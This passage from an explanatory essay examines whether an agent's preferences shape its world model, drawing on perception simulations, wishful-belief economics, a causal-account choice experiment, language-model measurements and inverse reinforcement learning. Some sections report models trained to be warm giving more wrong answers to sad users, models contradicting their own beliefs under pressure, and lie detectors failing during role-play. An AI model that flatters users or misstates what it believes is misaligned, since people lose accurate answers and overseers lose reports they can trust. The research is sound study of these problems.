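|---|---|---|
| Four, grouping levels that are equally good for eggs | 3.13 | 4.50 |
| Four, grouping neighbouring levels | 3.00 | 5.75 |
| Eight, one for each level | 3.13 | 5.81 |

If only eggs matter, selection favours the percepts in the first row. If eggs and food matter about equally, it favours those in the second row, which lose 0.13 units on eggs but gain 1.25 on food.

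In evolutionary simulations by Berke and colleagues, the difference between fitness-tuned and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent utility functions increased. This result depends on the assumption that one fixed perceptual system has to serve all the goals. Prakash and colleagues agree that selection acts only through fitness, but they hold the organism, its condition and the kind of action fixed, so their organisms have only one fitness function at a time.

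If perception could change with each goal, a frog could use one set of percepts for eggs and another for food, and neither would have to be accurate. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is mostly too inflexible to change in this way. The two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. A stick also looks much the same when a person stops wanting to burn it and starts wanting to fight with it.

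Berke and colleagues point out that an animal has to know how useful something is for its current purpose. Perceiving the average payoff over all its goals, as a defender of fitness-tuned perception might propose, wouldn't always be enough. In the frog example, the values for eggs and food add up to 9 at each of the four freshest levels, so a frog that perceived only the total couldn't distinguish the best level for food from one of the two best for eggs.

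Grouping neighbouring salt levels works for the frog because a small change in salt has only a small effect on eggs or food. Having several goals doesn't by itself explain why percepts should follow the order of the world. If each level's payoffs were random and unrelated to its neighbours', every way of grouping the eight levels into four pairs would do equally well on average. More goals would make extra percepts more useful, but they wouldn't favour any particular set of four. In 2012, Hoffman and Singh wrote that there was no principled reason to expect more fitness functions to produce accurate perception. Gradual payoffs are such a reason, and they seem common for quantities such as salt, temperature and distance.

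Unlike the maze experiments, these simulations don't rely on human brains, so they are better evidence about agents in general. But their results apply only to agents that resemble the simulated ones in the relevant ways. For example, a robot that can reconfigure its sensors for every task needs general-purpose perception less than one with a fixed camera does. The conclusion about fixed perception agrees with the theorem that competence at many goals requires accurate transition probabilities, though the theorem is about an agent's choices and the simulations are about its senses.

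People seem to combine general-purpose perception with special-purpose planning. Two people with different goals might see nearly the same obstacles but include different ones in their construals. If so, they would agree closely on a test of what they can see, but not on a test of what they used in their plans.

### When optimism is pleasant

So far, preferences have led agents to be accurate about whatever affects their success. But preferences can also make beliefs less accurate, through wishful thinking. Brunnermeier and Parker assume in *Optimal Expectations* that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Optimism makes people happier while they wait but leads to worse decisions, and the theory assumes that their beliefs strike the best balance between the two.

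In a simple version, a person looks forward to an outcome in one period and experiences it in the next. Apart from a discount factor, Brunnermeier and Parker define the person's well-being as

W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u],

where Ê[u] is the expected utility according to the person's beliefs and E[u] is the expected utility according to the true probabilities. The person acts to maximise Ê[u], without knowing that the beliefs are biased.

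Suppose the gardener sows a share *x* of a plot. The crop is worth 10*x* units if there is no frost and nothing if there is, and sowing costs 5*x*² units either way. The best share to sow equals the probability that there will be no frost. If that probability is 0.5, an accurate gardener sows half the plot and both expects and receives 1.25 units on average. A gardener who thinks the probability is 0.6 sows 60 per cent of the plot and expects 1.8 units on average, but receives 1.2.

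This bias increases anticipation by 0.55 units and reduces the result by only 0.05. Halving the bias would roughly halve the gain in anticipation, to 0.26, but would cut the loss to a quarter, 0.0125. Brunnermeier and Parker find that a small optimistic bias usually improves well-being, because small departures from the best action reduce the result very little.

In this example, a large bias improves it even more. A gardener who is certain there will be no frost sows the whole plot, looks forward to 5 units and receives nothing on average. According to the formula, this gardener is twice as well off as the accurate one. The formula gives anticipation as much weight as the harvest, and a smaller weight on anticipation would favour more accurate beliefs.

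Under this theory, agents with different preferences have a reason to hold different world models even if they have the same data and unlimited memory. A violinist who doesn't care about frost gains nothing from an optimistic forecast and can stay accurate. Someone who has bet that the tomatoes will die has a reason to overestimate the chance of frost. All three can still update by Bayes' rule, because Brunnermeier and Parker treat the bias as a choice of prior, so exchanging records would not necessarily make their forecasts agree.

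Limited capacity and wishful belief should produce different errors. An agent with limited capacity should know most about what most affects its success, while a wishful agent may be least accurate about the outcomes it most wants. The theory of wishful belief gives no reason to expect bias in an agent whose well-being doesn't depend on anticipation, so evidence of wishful belief in people would not be enough to predict it in such a machine.

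### Choosing between causal accounts

Some economic theories of politics assume that people adopt whichever account of the world lets them expect the best result. Suppose that most people wear masks during an epidemic and cases are low. The claim that masks do nothing then becomes attractive, because if it were true, people could avoid the inconvenience of masks and cases would stay just as low. If people stop wearing masks and cases rise, the claim that masks work becomes attractive, because it would mean there is an easy way to reduce cases.

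In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) tested this assumption on 414 people in a Zurich laboratory. In each round, a participant chose how much to invest by following one of two advisors. The advisors gave conflicting accounts of how the investment, the payoff and two coloured counters affected one another. Each advisor recommended an investment and predicted what the participant would earn by following either recommendation. The two accounts in each round had the same structure with the counters' roles swapped, so participants couldn't just choose the simpler one.

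Participants could check the accounts against 18 charts of the true relationships. For example, an advisor might claim that the investment affected the payoff only through the red counter. If this were true, the investment and the payoff would be unrelated once the red counter was held fixed. A chart that still showed a relationship would rule out the account. The researchers didn't explain this reasoning, so participants had to work it out themselves.

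In 14 rounds, exactly one advisor was right. The average participant followed that advisor in 10 of them, compared with the 7 expected by chance. Ambuehl and Thysen varied the accounts and their promises between rounds, which let them estimate how many people used each method of choosing. About three-fifths could use all the relevant evidence, although they still chose at random in roughly one round in five. People who chose by the payoffs instead of the evidence were usually cautious. An estimated 18.3 per cent of participants were cautious in this way (standard error 3.1 points), and only 3.8 per cent followed the most attractive promise (standard error 1.6). Tripling the payments had little effect on how often people followed the right advisor.

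In four further rounds, both advisors were wrong. Participants tended to follow the advisor whose account conflicted with fewer of the relationships in the charts, and were less likely to choose the one whose recommended investment was closer to the best amount. They seem to have judged an account mainly by whether it connected the right things, which an agent can do without considering which account it would like to be true.

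### Hope or misunderstanding

A choice that looks hopeful may instead be a mistake. To distinguish hope from error, Ambuehl and Thysen ran a second set of rounds without the causal accounts or charts, and told participants that one of the two advisors was right. With high stakes, following the first advisor paid about 72 francs if that advisor was right and 18 if not. Following the second paid about 48 francs if that advisor was right and 42 if not. A hopeful person would follow the first advisor, and a cautious person would follow the second.

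When the screen listed the two possible payments for each choice, fewer than one participant in ten made the hopeful choice. When the screen listed each advisor's predictions instead, about a third did. In this format, the first advisor predicts 72 francs for their own advice and 42 for the rival's, while the second advisor predicts 48 and 18. Someone who misreads each pair as the possible payments from following that advisor will think the first advisor's advice is better in both cases, and could choose it without being hopeful.

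In another version, one choice was better whichever advisor was right. It paid about 72 or 42 francs, while the alternative paid 48 or 18. Both hopeful and cautious people should take it, and almost everyone did when the screen listed the payments for each choice. When the screen listed each advisor's predictions instead, about a quarter of choices were wrong. Ignoring the lower payments wouldn't explain this mistake, because the better choice also had the higher maximum. The participants must have misunderstood what they could earn.

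Participants who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers made fewer hopeful choices when the screen listed the advisors' predictions. After adjusting for other characteristics, the difference in hopeful choices between the lowest and highest possible test scores was 44 percentage points. Test scores had no clear relationship with hopeful choices when the screen listed the payments for each choice. This pattern also suggests that most of the apparent hope was confusion.

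The design of an experiment can therefore change how common wishful thinking appears to be. An earlier draft, *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations* (2024), described following attractive promises as one of three main types of behaviour, and about 15 per cent of participants made choices consistent with this type. The earlier design didn't show people what they could expect to earn by following the competing advisor, which Ambuehl and Thysen suggest may have increased the number of hopeful choices.

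The later experiment is good evidence against one simple theory of how people choose between accounts, but weaker evidence about wishful belief in general. Participants could follow an advisor without believing the advisor's account. They typically spent about 80 minutes on the experiment, so they had little time to enjoy an optimistic belief. The researchers also deliberately excluded prior beliefs and political loyalties. People may be more wishful about their health or their country than about coloured counters, although Ambuehl and Thysen note that laboratory studies have rarely found behaviour that fits a taste for pleasant anticipation.

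The confusion over the advisors' predictions may be specific to human reasoning, and an artificial agent might have no trouble with either format. But researchers could still use the method to test one, giving it the same payments in both formats and including choices that are better in every case. This would help distinguish hope from misunderstanding, including in a language model that appears to engage in motivated reasoning.

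## Measurements on language models

A language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text. Pre-training repeatedly gives it part of a passage and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations or reward it for answers that people like. Any preferences the assistant has therefore come mostly after its knowledge, from post-training or instructions in a prompt.

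Two versions of one language model start with identical parameters, so they share an ontology about as closely as two systems can, and they have almost the same knowledge. If their predictions differ, the cause must be later training or the prompt. Comparing them can therefore show whether preferences change an existing world model. It is weak evidence about whether preferences shape a world model as it forms, because preferences introduced after pre-training can't have affected which distinctions the model learned during it.

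A model's answer depends on what it has stored in its parameters, how much of that it uses for the task, and what its training and prompt lead it to write. If an anxious gardener asks whether the tomatoes will survive the night, the model may have stored the temperature at which tomatoes freeze but fail to use it because most of the question was about watering. It may also predict that the plants will die and still write something reassuring. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's beliefs from its desires. A prompt or training can change what kind of text the model aims to produce, so its output can differ from the true probabilities even if its beliefs are unbiased.

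### What post-training leaves in place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied where base models and their post-trained versions store facts. They recorded a model's internal activations on a true statement, such as "Paris is in France". They then gave it a false one, such as "Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at a single layer and word with the one from the true statement. If this moved the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that position carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the model stored the fact.

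For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when the researchers inserted them into the post-trained version, but activations from the post-trained version often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations usable and added new ones. The direction inside the network that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed.

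These results suggest that post-training changes behaviour more than it changes stored facts. However, the statements were about simple things, such as cities, translations and which of two numbers is larger. Two models could store all of these facts in the same places and still assign different probabilities to a recession.

### Probabilities before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured uncertain judgements directly. They compared eleven base models with their post-trained versions on 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. Each model gave the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. If these are *s* and *f* per cent, the score for the scenario is

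s − (100 − f).

Post-training lowered the average score in all five pairs from the Qwen family, by between 5.6 and 16.2 points. It raised the score in all four Llama pairs, by between 15.2 and 40.9 points. Architecture and pre-training were the same within each pair, so post-training must have changed the probabilities that the models gave. (Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60 per cent of the time, which makes their comparisons less certain.)

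The score is the amount by which a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100 per cent, which doesn't support Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation of a positive score as optimism. A model scores 10 if it puts success at 70 per cent and failure at 40, or the reverse. A model that puts success at 95 per cent and failure at 5 scores zero, however unlikely success really is. A positive score may therefore reflect a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge something close to this for GPT-5.4-mini, which on average put both success and failure above 50 per cent.

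The scenarios also have no known answers, so the experiment can't show whether post-training made the models more or less accurate. When a scenario stated the relevant probability, all 16 models in a wider comparison repeated it correctly. The inconsistency appeared only when the models had to estimate a probability themselves.

### Warmth and accuracy

Models trained to be warm provide more direct evidence. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average.

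The warm models seem to have kept most of their knowledge. Four of the five scored about as well as before on a broad multiple-choice test, and all five did so on mathematics. The gap in errors between the warm and original models was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. A model's parameters don't change when a user sounds sad, so the extra errors must come from how the model uses its knowledge or what it chooses to write.

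Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models were about as reliable as the originals or better, which suggested that warmth was the cause. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The average changes in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, are given below.

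| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on these conversations did about the same harm with or without warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions. If they are right, the harm came mainly from the difference in data and little from the tone.

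The two studies may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold control on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while at least two of the three models in the later study had only 8 billion. In the earlier study, the 8-billion-parameter model was the only one to lose accuracy on the broad multiple-choice test, so smaller models may be easier to damage. The controls also differ, and a cold, concise rewrite might itself improve a model's answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the larger models on the original, warm and cold replies.

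Shi and colleagues also trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Training on warm replies didn't change the Llama model's accuracy on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. But its score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise reports, fell from 0.50 to 0.27. We would expect this if warmth changed the model's statements but not its knowledge. However, the MASK test had only 125 questions, and its results were erratic. Training on the larger set of conversations roughly doubled the Qwen model's score, whether the replies were warm or not.

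A warm model may agree with a sad user only because it has learned that agreement is expected in this kind of conversation. Its agreement would then resemble wishful belief only superficially, since a wishful thinker is mistaken about the world.

### The same case with different stakes

Researchers can also leave the parameters unchanged and specify the preferences in the prompt. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) did this with nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result.

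Each case came with 16 prompts. Some required a probability and others a decision, with varying stakes. For example, one prompt might offer a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. In another, a missed case might be four times as bad as a false alarm, and in a third, the model might have to act whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. An agent that maximises expected utility would make the same decision in all three.

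Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could account for all its answers. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. A single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. These models behaved roughly like Savage's ideal agent, using one set of probabilities with whatever utilities the prompt supplied.

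Weaker models were less consistent. Many needed a higher probability to place a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, although Smolin and Wilder note that this could be due to risk aversion.

The main analysis estimated a separate decision threshold for each prompt, so it could miss one kind of influence. If mentioning a serious mistake raised the model's belief by the same amount in log-odds in every case, the analysis would record a lower threshold and an unchanged belief. This is the usual difficulty of separating belief from desire by observing choices. A stricter version took the thresholds from the instructions and predicted decisions in forms and areas it hadn't been fitted to. It still worked well for the most capable models, so large hidden shifts in belief seem unlikely, at least for them.

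An instruction about stakes is a very mild preference, since it lasts for one answer and the model has never had to learn anything in pursuit of it. The result shows that a capable model can keep its predictions separate from a goal given in a prompt, but not that it would do so with a goal that had guided its training.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's predictions vary without any change in preferences. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case and then collected several probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage the model had written. Two copies of a model with the same parameters, evidence and instructions can therefore use different parts of the information available to them. To show that preferences affect predictions, an experiment has to find differences larger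 than those between such copies.

### Personas and role-play

A persona is a character that a prompt tells the model to adopt. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested four models, now long superseded, with 19 personas on 24 sets of reasoning questions. On average, scores were 33 per cent lower with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. ChatGPT-3.5 could correctly answer a question as the able-bodied person after failing it as the disabled one, so it had the knowledge it needed. The result shows that a prompt can easily stop a model from using knowledge it has, though disability isn't a preference and the result mainly reveals a stereotype.

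Political personas come closer to the question, because partisans often want particular claims to be true. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) report that earlier experiments found personas can bias models in ways similar to human motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by the conclusion they want to reach. Pate and colleagues tested whether ten models would do the same without a persona, by repeating four political studies that originally involved 8,558 people. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position on an energy law.

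The models received the same information and motivating instructions, but their responses mostly didn't follow the human pattern. For opinions, the rank correlation between people and models, which is 1 when both order the experimental conditions identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated, ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and most of the values weren't statistically significant. Many models also declined to answer so often that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons. The studies measured support for policies and the perceived strength of arguments, so they can't show whether the models' factual predictions changed.

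*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) comes closer to testing factual judgement. It used models in place of human participants who rated the accuracy of political headlines. People rated headlines that suited their own politics as more accurate than those that suited the other side. Gemma, one of the models, reproduced the order of the ratings but with smaller differences between them.

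Role-play is enough to explain this result. If a model has to answer as a conservative or liberal participant would, a biased rating is the correct answer, and it may show that the model has accurate beliefs about partisans. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that partisan personas polarised the messages that models endorsed, and it warns against treating such responses as stable attitudes.

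Fine-tuning might change a model more deeply than asking it to play a role. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained on the reactions of someone with either a positive or a negative belief. The training changed how confident the models were, how readily they gave up on hard problems and how much they trusted others. Accuracy on factual questions differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between the positive and negative versions of two models. In a third, Qwen3-8B, it was between 1.5 and 5.5 points lower for negative beliefs. Stating the belief in a prompt reproduced the changes in behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so most of these changes didn't require fine-tuning.

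*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes one explanation, the persona selection model. To predict a passage, a model has to infer what sort of person wrote it, so pre-training teaches it to adopt whichever persona fits the context. Both prompting and fine-tuning could then work by making one persona more likely. But role-play may not explain everything, because the same paper cites evidence that fine-tuning can implant false facts that behave much like real knowledge, although those that contradict basic facts about the world are fragile.

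Examining a model's internals doesn't yet settle which of these has happened. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tried eight methods for detecting truth or deception from a model's activations. Many failed when the model played someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. A better behavioural test is to remove the persona and ask for the same prediction again. If the accurate answer returns, the persona changed only what the model used or wrote. But while the persona is in place, the model may also plan with the persona's predictions, which would then be its working world model.

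### Separately trained networks

Versions of one model share a history, so comparing them can't show whether networks with different histories would arrive at the same world model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which more capable networks increasingly converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or whether they process words or images. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but its evidence comes from measurements on trained networks.

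A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Two networks may use different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare the points directly, but they can compare each point's neighbours. Suppose two networks process the same 1,001 photographs. For each photograph, we find the ten closest others in the first network and the ten closest in the second. The similarity score is the average proportion of neighbours that the two lists share. Unrelated networks would score about 1 per cent by chance, since each list contains ten of the 1,000 other photographs. Researchers can also compare a vision network with a language model by giving the vision network the photographs and the language model their captions.

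Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points, including their distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that many scores rise with network size even without real convergence. For example, if researchers report the best match between any two layers, a deeper network has more chances to match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, and measuring how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between neighbours were not similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that structure converges rather than geometry.

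Two networks with similar representations can still make different predictions. They could represent each evening's weather identically and get a perfect similarity score, but the last layer, which turns the representation into a prediction, might have different weights in each network. One network could then give a 60 per cent chance of frost where the other gives 20 per cent.

Equal predictions don't guarantee a high score either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a result that, in a common class of predictive models, the predictions determine the representations only up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch. Suppose one network places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is closest to the first. If another network multiplies the first coordinate by 3, the third input becomes the closest to the first, but the network's last layer can divide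 that coordinate by 3 and make the same predictions.

These comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of preferences. The networks were trained on different tasks, such as labelling photographs and predicting words, but they weren't agents that wanted different things to happen. They also learned from photographs and text that people had chosen to make, and those choices could lead the networks to agree whatever their objectives.

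### The missing comparison

There is little direct evidence. A limited search found no experiment that trains language models from the start with the same data and architecture but different goals, then compares their predictions. The closest comparison is between base models and their post-trained versions, but their goals diverge only after pre-training, and the post-trained versions have also seen extra text.

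Researchers could adapt the test suggested for planning agents, in which agents with different rewards learn from the same recorded data. They would train many copies of a small model to predict the same passages in the same order, while also rewarding half of the copies for one goal and half for another. They would then use the same neutral prompt to get each copy's probabilities for events with known outcomes. If these probabilities differed more between copies with different goals than between copies with the same goal, and this gap was larger in smaller models, limited capacity would be the likely reason.

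## Predicting an agent whose preferences differ or are unknown

People often predict someone who wants different things by asking what they would do with that person's goals. Formally, an observer combines their own world model with the other agent's utility function and works out the best action. This often works. For example, an observer with both of the valley's forecasts can predict perfectly when the dyke keeper will close the gate, because the keeper also has the flood forecast and closes the gate on exactly the mornings when a flood is coming.

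Suppose the keeper also takes charge of an orchard, with the same stakes as the grower's greenhouse. The observer expects the keeper to heat only on the 30 per cent of mornings with frost. But the keeper has no frost forecast and so, like the grower without one, does best to heat every morning. The observer is wrong on 70 per cent of mornings, despite knowing the keeper's goals exactly and having predicted the keeper's actions at the dyke perfectly for years.

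The direction of the error depends on the stakes. If heating cost 20 units instead of 10, the keeper would never heat, and the observer would be wrong on the frosty mornings instead. Observers who know less than the agent also make mistakes. The grower, who has no flood forecast, would expect the keeper to leave the gate open every morning and would be surprised by every closure. An observer who knows more than the agent can also be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza drone's map marks a motorway as the delivery address, and anyone with a correct map would expect the drone to land at the customer's door.

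A better method uses the agent's goals first to predict what it will find worth knowing, and then to predict what it will do with that knowledge. The frost forecast would save the keeper 7 units a morning and costs 5, so a keeper who knows this will buy it and heat only when there is frost. From then on, the shortcut works again. If the forecast cost 8 units, or if the keeper had room for only one forecast, the keeper would keep heating every morning and the error would persist.

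A keeper who doesn't know the forecast's value has to learn it by trial. The forecast saves 10 units on each frost-free morning and nothing on the others. After 20 mornings, the standard error of its average saving is about 1 unit, which is small enough to be fairly sure that the forecast is worth 5. A grower who took over the dyke would need about 240 mornings to be equally sure about the flood forecast. Until then, the grower would leave the gate open. An observer who expected otherwise would be wrong on only one morning in ten, but the loss on each of those mornings would be 100 units. The shortcut's errors about rare events can therefore last longest and do the most damage.

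### Inferring goals or beliefs from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The standard methods assume that the observer knows how the environment works and that the agent acts more or less optimally in it. Even then, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward to

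r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where γ discounts later rewards. Whatever the formula subtracts at one step comes back, on average, at the next. The changes therefore add up to Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and its choices stay the same.

If the environment changes, the old values of E[Φ(s′)] no longer match the states that follow, and the two rewards may favour different actions. An observer can therefore explain all of an agent's past behaviour and still mispredict what it will do in a new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that inferred rewards carry over to new environments if the observer has watched the agent in environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, even if the reward remains partly unknown.

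An observer makes a simpler mistake by attributing the wrong world model to an agent. An observer who wrongly thinks the keeper has the frost forecast will see the heaters burning on frost-free mornings, and may conclude that the keeper likes a warm orchard or doesn't mind paying for fuel. That observer would expect the heating to continue after the keeper bought the forecast, but it would stop on most mornings.

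An agent may also ignore something it cares about because it isn't paying attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that the standard methods treat all of a person's demonstrations as if they reflected the same pattern of attention. Its method directs the person's attention to features that the first demonstrations left unclear, then collects more demonstrations. It fits a single reward to both sets of demonstrations but allows attention to differ between them.

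When an observer knows the goals, behaviour can reveal the world model instead, as in the test with artificial frosts. In another of Levine's examples, an agent chooses between two treatments, which we can call a tablet and an injection, and a hidden variable determines which one can work. An experimenter sets the variable so that it favours the tablet with probability α, and raises α until the agent switches from the injection to the tablet. Suppose the agent believes that the tablet cures a share *p* of the patients it can help, and the injection a share *q* of the rest. If the agent wants to cure as many patients as possible, it will switch when

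αp = (1 − α)q.

A switch at α = 0.4 means the agent believes *p* is 1.5 times *q*. The experimenter could find *p* and *q* separately by offering a choice between the tablet and a treatment with a known success rate.

As before, the observer must be right about the agent's goal. An agent that considered the treatments equally effective but cared 1.5 times as much about the patients who need the tablet would also switch at 0.4.

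Observers can use known goals to learn an agent's model and then use the model to infer unknown goals. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) does this for people who steer a robot by remote control. An algorithm uses tasks with known goals to learn how a person thinks the controls work, assuming the person acts nearly optimally given that understanding. It then infers what the person is trying to do on a new task. The method assumes that the person's understanding stays the same between tasks, which is reasonable for a practised operator but would be less so for the dyke keeper, who has a reason to change world models when the goal changes.

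*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) infers an agent's reward and its beliefs about the task together. The method recovered both for a simulated agent whose true reward and beliefs the researchers knew. It assumes that the agent acts optimally given its own reward and beliefs, and it searches only a limited family of possible tasks.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates how much a language model values each state from its actions and internal activations, with separate estimates for before and after it reasons. The formula uses the state each action actually leads to, so if the model is mistaken about where an action leads, the mistake will look like a preference unless researchers measure the model's beliefs separately.

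### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

All these methods assume that the agent is rational in some specified way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how little an observer can infer without such an assumption. The paper divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every state couldn't rule out any reward function. Whatever an assistant did to serve the agent, its worst-case regret would be at least half the maximum possible regret.

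The observer cannot rule out absurd explanations by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward. A few more lines of code turn any pair that explains the behaviour into a program for the behaviour itself, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the behaviour. In one, the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and does whatever the observer saw the agent do. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each thing it does and 0 for anything else.

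A realistic account of a person needs more detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such an account is therefore more complex than the absurd ones. Their result about opposite goals is firmer. Given any planner and reward, we can reverse the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, which leaves the behaviour the same and the program hardly any longer. For example, a keeper who heats the orchard every morning may want to save the trees, or may want to kill them and believe that heaters cool the air.

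People can still infer one another's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. These assumptions are probably less reliable when applied to an AI system whose mistakes are unlike human ones.

Ordinary bets reveal an agent's beliefs only if money is worth the same to the agent in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) argues that this is a reasonable assumption only when the agent has no stake in which state occurs, which rules out a gardener who cares whether there is frost. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) proposes asking the agent about a proxy, a related event in which the agent has no stake once the state is settled. For the gardener, the proxy might be a thermometer reading,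 since the gardener cares about the frost and not the reading. Tsakas shows that with a suitable proxy, the agent's beliefs about the proxy in each state determine the agent's beliefs about the states. The method can also distinguish wishful beliefs from a difference in stakes.

The observer could also change what the agent knows, for example by giving the keeper the frost forecast for free. If the keeper then heats only on frosty mornings, they probably heated every morning before because they lacked information. If the keeper still heats every morning, the observer can ask how likely the keeper thinks frost is, which would help show whether the keeper distrusts the forecast or simply likes the heat.

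### Bounds on behaviour in a new environment

An observer who can't identify an agent's world model may still be able to rule out some of its possible actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate when this is possible. They assume the agent has a causal world model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, and that the observer can measure this utility. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the training environment. The agent then moves to a new environment.

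In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the training patients, 40 per cent had blood pressure at a level we can call 1. Treatment B worked for all of these patients and A worked for half. Each treatment worked for a third of the other patients. The AI's new patients all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. It seems obvious that the AI will choose B.

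But training showed how the treatments work at level 1 only for patients who were there naturally. The AI may believe anything about how the other 60 per cent would respond if a drug put them there. In its world model, treatment B could therefore work for 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment A for 20 to 80 per cent. B's advantage over A could be anywhere from 40 − 80 = −40 to 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points. Since the AI may believe either treatment is better, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about everything in training. B's success rate is 80 per cent and A's is 20 in one model, while B's is 40 and A's is 80 in the other.

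The observer can predict more if the new conditions were common in training. Suppose that a share *z* of the training patients were at level 1, with the same results as before. Treatment B would work for at least a share *z* of all patients, and A for at most *z*/2 + (1 − *z*). The AI is certain to prefer B if *z* is greater than two-thirds.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions and vary the new environment. The original training data gives the following ranges.

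| What the observer knows | B's advantage in the AI's world model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure at level 1, and the AI's beliefs match training exactly | −40 to 80 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs may differ from training by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance | −55 to 88 |
| The same as in the top row, but the AI pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of the healthy patients as healthy | −64 to 82 |
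| The new patients are older, and 90 per cent of them are at level 1 | −55 to 100 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but the AI doesn't know what | −100 to 100 |

The ranges for the AI's own idea of health and for older patients may be wider than necessary. The bottom row applies no matter what the AI did in training, so an unspecified change makes the evidence from its past choices useless for this prediction. Experience in several environments and knowledge of which causes the variables share both narrow the range.

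Even in the training environment, an observer can't infer some of an AI's beliefs from its decisions. For example, the observer can't tell whether the AI believes that a particular patient would have done better as a member of another group, because any behaviour is compatible with a belief that the group makes no difference.

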